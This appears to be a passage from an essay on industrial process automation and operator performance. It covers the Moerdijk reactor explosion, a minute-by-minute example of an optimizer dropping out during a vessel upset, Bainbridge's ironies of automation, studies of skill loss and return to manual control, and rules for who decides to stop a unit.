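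Engineers had set up the control system for normal production, when an operator could enter a heating rate and the system would hold it. It had no such routine for heating after a catalyst change, so the panel operator had to keep adjusting the heat by hand. He was aiming for 50 °C an hour, a rate he had agreed with the team leader and a process engineer. The design documents specified 30 °C an hour, but that figure had disappeared from the work instructions over the years. The control software also linked the loops, so a change in the temperature of a liquid flow altered its volume, and the level in one separation vessel affected the flow to the other reactor. Leveson adds in her 2026 paper that software features the designers had deliberately included made the reaction harder for the operators to control.

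At 22:16 the protection system shut the vent to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the vent stayed shut for the remaining 32 minutes.

The vent had already closed once that evening and reopened. Leveson says in one passage that the protective logic reset itself, and in another that someone reopened the vent by hand. The difference matters because an automatic reset would have given the operator reason to expect another. If he had reopened the vent himself, he knew that it was his job and may have missed the message, which appeared in a long list of others. The Dutch Safety Board could not explain why there was no second reset.

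The shared belief that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst came from a 1977 test in which Shell heated the two together to 130 °C. In 2011 the supplier changed how it made the catalyst, which then contained more of one type of chromium compound, and nobody at Shell noticed the change from the new safety sheet. In 2010 a reactor of the same design at Shell's plant in Nanhai, China, had run away during heating and become hundreds of degrees hotter than its designers thought possible. The operators there suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak.

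More automation would have helped the panel operator, who had too much to adjust at once. It would not necessarily have prevented the explosion, because the engineers who programmed it would have shared the belief about the catalyst. A learned optimizer would have had the same problem, because a simulator built by those engineers would have left out the reaction, and the plant had only four or five start-ups of this kind in 15 years to learn from. With a target of 50 °C an hour and the temperature rising too slowly, the optimizer would probably also have added heat at 21:28.

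### How an added layer blurs authority

At Moerdijk the operator sometimes ran the temperature controls by hand and sometimes left them to the system. Leveson asks whether this confused him about which of them was in control, and the official report contains no answer. An optimizer would make such overlaps more common. Suppose an operator lowers the feed to a vessel from 80 cubic metres an hour to 60 because something looks wrong, and five minutes later the optimizer sets it back to 80. Engineers can prevent this by locking the optimizer out of any setpoint that an operator has changed. But the optimizer could still counteract the change through the setpoints it still controls, for example by raising the flow from another source. A much simpler device did this at Toledo, where an operator cut the light crude and a pump automatically replaced it with heavy crude.

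Operators may also not know which loops the software is controlling. Kluge, Nazir and Manca write in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* that in the early days of automation, control loops were run from the plant floor or small local control rooms, where an operator could get the necessary information with a few actions in one place. An optimizer may control twelve setpoints today and nine tomorrow, with only small status marks on a screen to show the difference. The supervisor at Buncefield who diverted the wrong pipeline had identified the right tank but was mistaken about which pipeline was feeding it.

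In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, human factors engineer Dave Strobhar describes two operators who ran the same type of unit with advanced process control, software that uses a model of the plant to adjust many setpoints together. When a belt broke on a cooling fan, one operator foresaw that the software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He adjusted the model to hold the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. When the feed was cut on the other operator's unit, that operator could say only that the software had done it.

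These are two anecdotes, and the first operator isn't a perfect example to follow, because cutting the feed to a unit that is losing its cooling is usually the safe response. His decision worked because the repair was quick, but he at least knew what he was overriding.

Managers can misjudge the software too. At Moerdijk, they assumed that experienced staff could manage the heating by hand, then assigned two people who had never done it. A manager may assume that an optimizer is monitoring the unit and send experienced people elsewhere, although it may be switched off during start-ups and upsets, when those people are needed most. At Texas City, an experienced supervisor left during the start-up and nobody with similar experience took over. Software designed only for steady production could not have done that supervisor's job.

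### A handover, minute by minute

The most difficult moment is when the optimizer returns control during an upset. Suppose operators used to keep a 100 cubic metre vessel half full, with 60 cubic metres an hour flowing through it, and an optimizer now keeps it 70 per cent full with a flow of 80 cubic metres an hour. If the optimizer switches off, the ordinary control loops keep the last setpoints it gave them.

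| Time | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 70% | The outlet valve jams and lets out only 50 m³ an hour |
| 14:04 | 72% | A power dip stops a pump elsewhere, the optimizer loses some of its readings, and it switches off |
| 14:10 | 75% | The high-level alarm sounds; the operator, busy with the pump, expects the optimizer to cut the feed |
| 14:20 | 80% | The operator notices that the optimizer is off, sees a signal of 100% to the outlet valve and waits for the level to fall |
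| 14:30 | 85% | The level is still rising, and the operator sends someone to look at the valve |
| 14:40 | 90% | The outside operator reports that the valve has jammed, and the operator stops the feed |
| 15:00 | 100% | The vessel would have overflowed |

In this example, nobody is careless and the level gauge works throughout. The operator still loses the first ten minutes after the alarm waiting for software that is no longer running, and the next ten assuming that the valve is in the position it was commanded to take, as operators did at Milford Haven.

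The operator may also misjudge how urgent the problem is. When the alarm sounds, the vessel has room for 25 cubic metres. An operator who remembers the old feed of 60 cubic metres an hour will expect the vessel to gain 10 an hour and fill in two and a half hours. It is actually gaining 30 an hour and will fill in 50 minutes. Under the old settings, the same jammed valve would have caused an overflow in five hours. The optimizer cut that to one hour and then left the operator to respond.

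### What operators lose by watching

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, makes the classic argument about automation handing control back to an operator. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the others, including handling most emergencies. Operators then have to do the hardest tasks, which they have practised least.

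She divided what operators lose into skill and knowledge. A practised operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, but an unpractised one tends to make it swing around the target and, when the plant responds badly, cannot easily tell whether something is broken or the adjustment was wrong. Knowledge of the plant's current state takes time to build up, so operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. In the example, an operator who started doing this at the 14:10 alarm would be ready between 14:25 and 14:40, 20 to 35 minutes before the overflow. If the optimizer had kept the vessel 85 per cent full, the overflow would have come at 14:30.

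Asking operators to watch the automation more closely does not solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She also noted that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it can correct no further. So she wanted automation to fail obviously, and to report unusual movements even while it was coping with them.

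Her paper is five pages long and relies more on reasoning and older studies than on new data. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the same problems persisted. The review used published cases, which cannot show how common the problems are. Plants may already have better evidence. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), recovery from alarms is still mostly manual because the causes vary so much, and plants log what operators do but rarely analyse it. Those logs could show how well operators perform after an optimizer switches off, compared with operators who were in control all along.

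The most direct measurement of skill loss comes from Lamar University in Texas. James Henry trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a simulated debutaniser, the type of column that overfilled at Milford Haven, and then let advanced process control run it. Strobhar, whose Center for Operator Performance commissioned the work, reports in *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (Chemical Processing, 2023) that the students lost about 10 per cent of their skill after one week. After two weeks their accuracy had dropped from 60 per cent to about 30, and it stayed there however long the software ran.

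Three weeks of training is very little, and newly learned skills probably fade faster than those an operator has used for ten years. Strobhar also expects the numbers to differ for real operators, but the pattern to be similar. If the pattern holds, plants that switch the software off for an occasional week of practice would see most of the skill loss return within a fortnight. He suggests an hour of practice in each shift instead, but has no data on whether that is enough.

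A larger experiment tested the handover, though with students and in air traffic control. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 participants a simulated sector of airspace. The software separated aircraft on conflicting courses by itself for half of them, and only highlighted pairs that might conflict for the rest, who decided what to do. The software missed six of 30 conflicts in both groups. Participants who had been making the decisions themselves resolved the missed conflicts faster. Both groups caught fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload was higher than usual for them, and an upset in a plant raises everyone's workload.

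A refinery would not keep using an optimizer that failed one time in five. Real failures are rarer and therefore more surprising, so the students' results are probably too optimistic. On the other hand, trained operators know their plants far better than these students knew their airspace. The direction of the result agrees with an earlier meta-analysis, summarised by Griffiths and colleagues, in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but made people worse at taking over.

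Their findings on trust are less clear. Participants caught more of the missed conflicts when they trusted the software more than they usually did, but in the team's previous study, higher trust had made participants slower. Griffiths and colleagues call for more research, and neither result is a sound basis for a training programme.

Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, told Chemical Processing that when software does something inexplicable, "the operator is obligated to turn it off". This rule is sensible for conventional software, whose behaviour an experienced operator can usually work out. It is harder to apply to a learned optimizer, which may be useful because it finds settings that people would not. Under Ashcraft's rule, the operators at Yokkaichi would have had to stop the software whenever its valve movements puzzled them.

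One remedy is to show operators the reason for a suggestion. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a panel for a simulated formaldehyde plant that displays the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds. Operators who agree with the panel's suggestion acknowledge it and follow the steps. This keeps the decision with a person, but Bainbridge warned that people who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice at working them out.

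### What dropping out solves

There is a good case for an optimizer that switches itself off during an upset. Software that learned from steady production is likely to be wrong then, and it can't send harmful commands once it is off. Operators at Milford Haven, for example, reserved their optimizer for stable running.

In steady running, the software also relieves operators of dull work. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller replaced about 48 rounds of valve adjustment every 12 hours, and operators can now spend that time looking for early signs of trouble. But the adjustments also kept operators in practice, so they will be rustier when they have to make them again.

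How much practice operators get depends partly on how often the software is off. *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older Oil & Gas Journal article, cites one survey in which advanced controllers ran 86 per cent of the time and another, of ethylene plants, in which they ran 77 per cent. At those rates, the controllers are off for 51 to 84 days a year. Even 51 days, if spread evenly, would give operators about a day of practice a week. If those days came in one seven-week stretch, they would do little to maintain operators' skills for the rest of the year. More reliable software would reduce practice in both cases.

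The best evidence that automation helps in an upset comes from a test of 11 working operators at a Canadian ethylene plant, run on a detailed simulator. *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022) reports the test, and Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* also describes it. In the simulation, a refrigeration compressor tripped and the operators had to isolate the plant. One valve stayed open when they tried to close it, but their screens showed it as closed. Each operator faced four versions of the emergency, with and without a program called "safe park" that carried out most of the routine steps, and with either about 250 alarms or about five.

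Safe park reduced the operators' own actions from about 120 to eight. It also reduced their perceived workload and the amount of gas flared before they found the faulty valve. Reducing the alarms lowered the workload too, but made almost no difference to the flaring. The improvements ranged from 35 to 70 per cent across the measures.

Those effects are large, but the operators knew in advance that a valve would fail, unlike in a real emergency. The plant had also used this kind of automation for about 20 years, so working without it was unfamiliar. Part of the measured benefit may therefore reflect the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge predicted.

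Unlike an optimizer that drops out, safe park starts when the upset begins and follows a fixed sequence that engineers wrote for a known emergency and tested on a simulator. The experiment is good evidence for writing such sequences, and it suggests that a plant should not rely on an optimizer dropping out when conditions become difficult.

An optimizer that switches off stops sending bad commands, but the operator still has to deal with whatever situation it has created. Better fallback settings can make that situation easier to handle. If the control system in the example had returned the feed to 60 cubic metres an hour when the optimizer switched off at 14:04, the vessel would have gained only 10 cubic metres an hour. It would have overflowed at 16:52 instead of 15:00, even if the operator had done nothing. This works only when the old settings are safe in the new situation, which engineers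 have to check in advance.

### Who decides to stop

Shell trained its operators to "Stabilize, Slowdown, and Stop" when a process went beyond preset limits. At Moerdijk, the work instructions omitted the critical limits or misstated them. The policy also made an exception for start-ups, when some readings stay in alarm for long periods, as long as the situation was not unsafe. The operators had to judge whether it was unsafe while holding a false belief about the catalyst. The unit also had manual trip switches, which nobody used. Leveson objects that policies like Shell's do little for safety and that companies use them to blame operators after an accident.

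The nitrogen flow was below its design figure and the heating rate was above its own. A written rule to stop heating when either was out of range would probably have halted the start-up, even though the nitrogen figure was wrong. But if the operators had then raised the flow to 475 kilograms an hour and carried on, they would have met the nitrogen limit with less than a third of what the unit needed. The instructions had once included limits on both, but staff cut them to keep the document short because they thought the heating phase was harmless. Each limit therefore needs an owner whose agreement is required to delete it.

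Whether a person or a machine should act on the limit depends on the time available. Bainbridge advised shutting down automatically wherever this is simple and cheap, and relying on people only if the process can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. At Moerdijk, no operator could have responded in time once the pressure began rising from 7 bar to at least 93 in under two minutes, with 23 seconds' warning from the temperature alarms. The vent was shut for 32 minutes, which was long enough for a person to reopen it or stop the heating if instructed to. Stopping the heating at 22:16 might not have been enough, since the reaction may already have been sustaining itself. At Nanhai, opening the vent in time was one of several things that prevented an explosion.

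The rules should also state who may switch the optimizer off, which limits switch it off automatically, and who decides that it can resume. Until that person agrees, the control system should refuse the optimizer's setpoints, so that it cannot raise the feed again during a brief calm. In the example, a rule to cut the feed when the level passed 85 per cent and was still rising would have taken effect at 14:30, ten minutes before the operator acted, and nobody would have needed to know about the valve. The person with the authority to stop the unit should also stay away from the controls, unlike the managers at Milford Haven.

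Every shutdown leads to a restart, and the explosions at Moerdijk and Texas City both happened during start-ups, so a strict limit that stops a healthy unit several times a year could increase the total risk. This is a strong argument for an intermediate state in which the unit is stable but takes in little or no feed, such as safe park or the circulation that managers at Toledo considered. Entering that state is less disruptive than a full shutdown, so engineers can set lower limits for it, and operators have less reason to wait for more signs of trouble.
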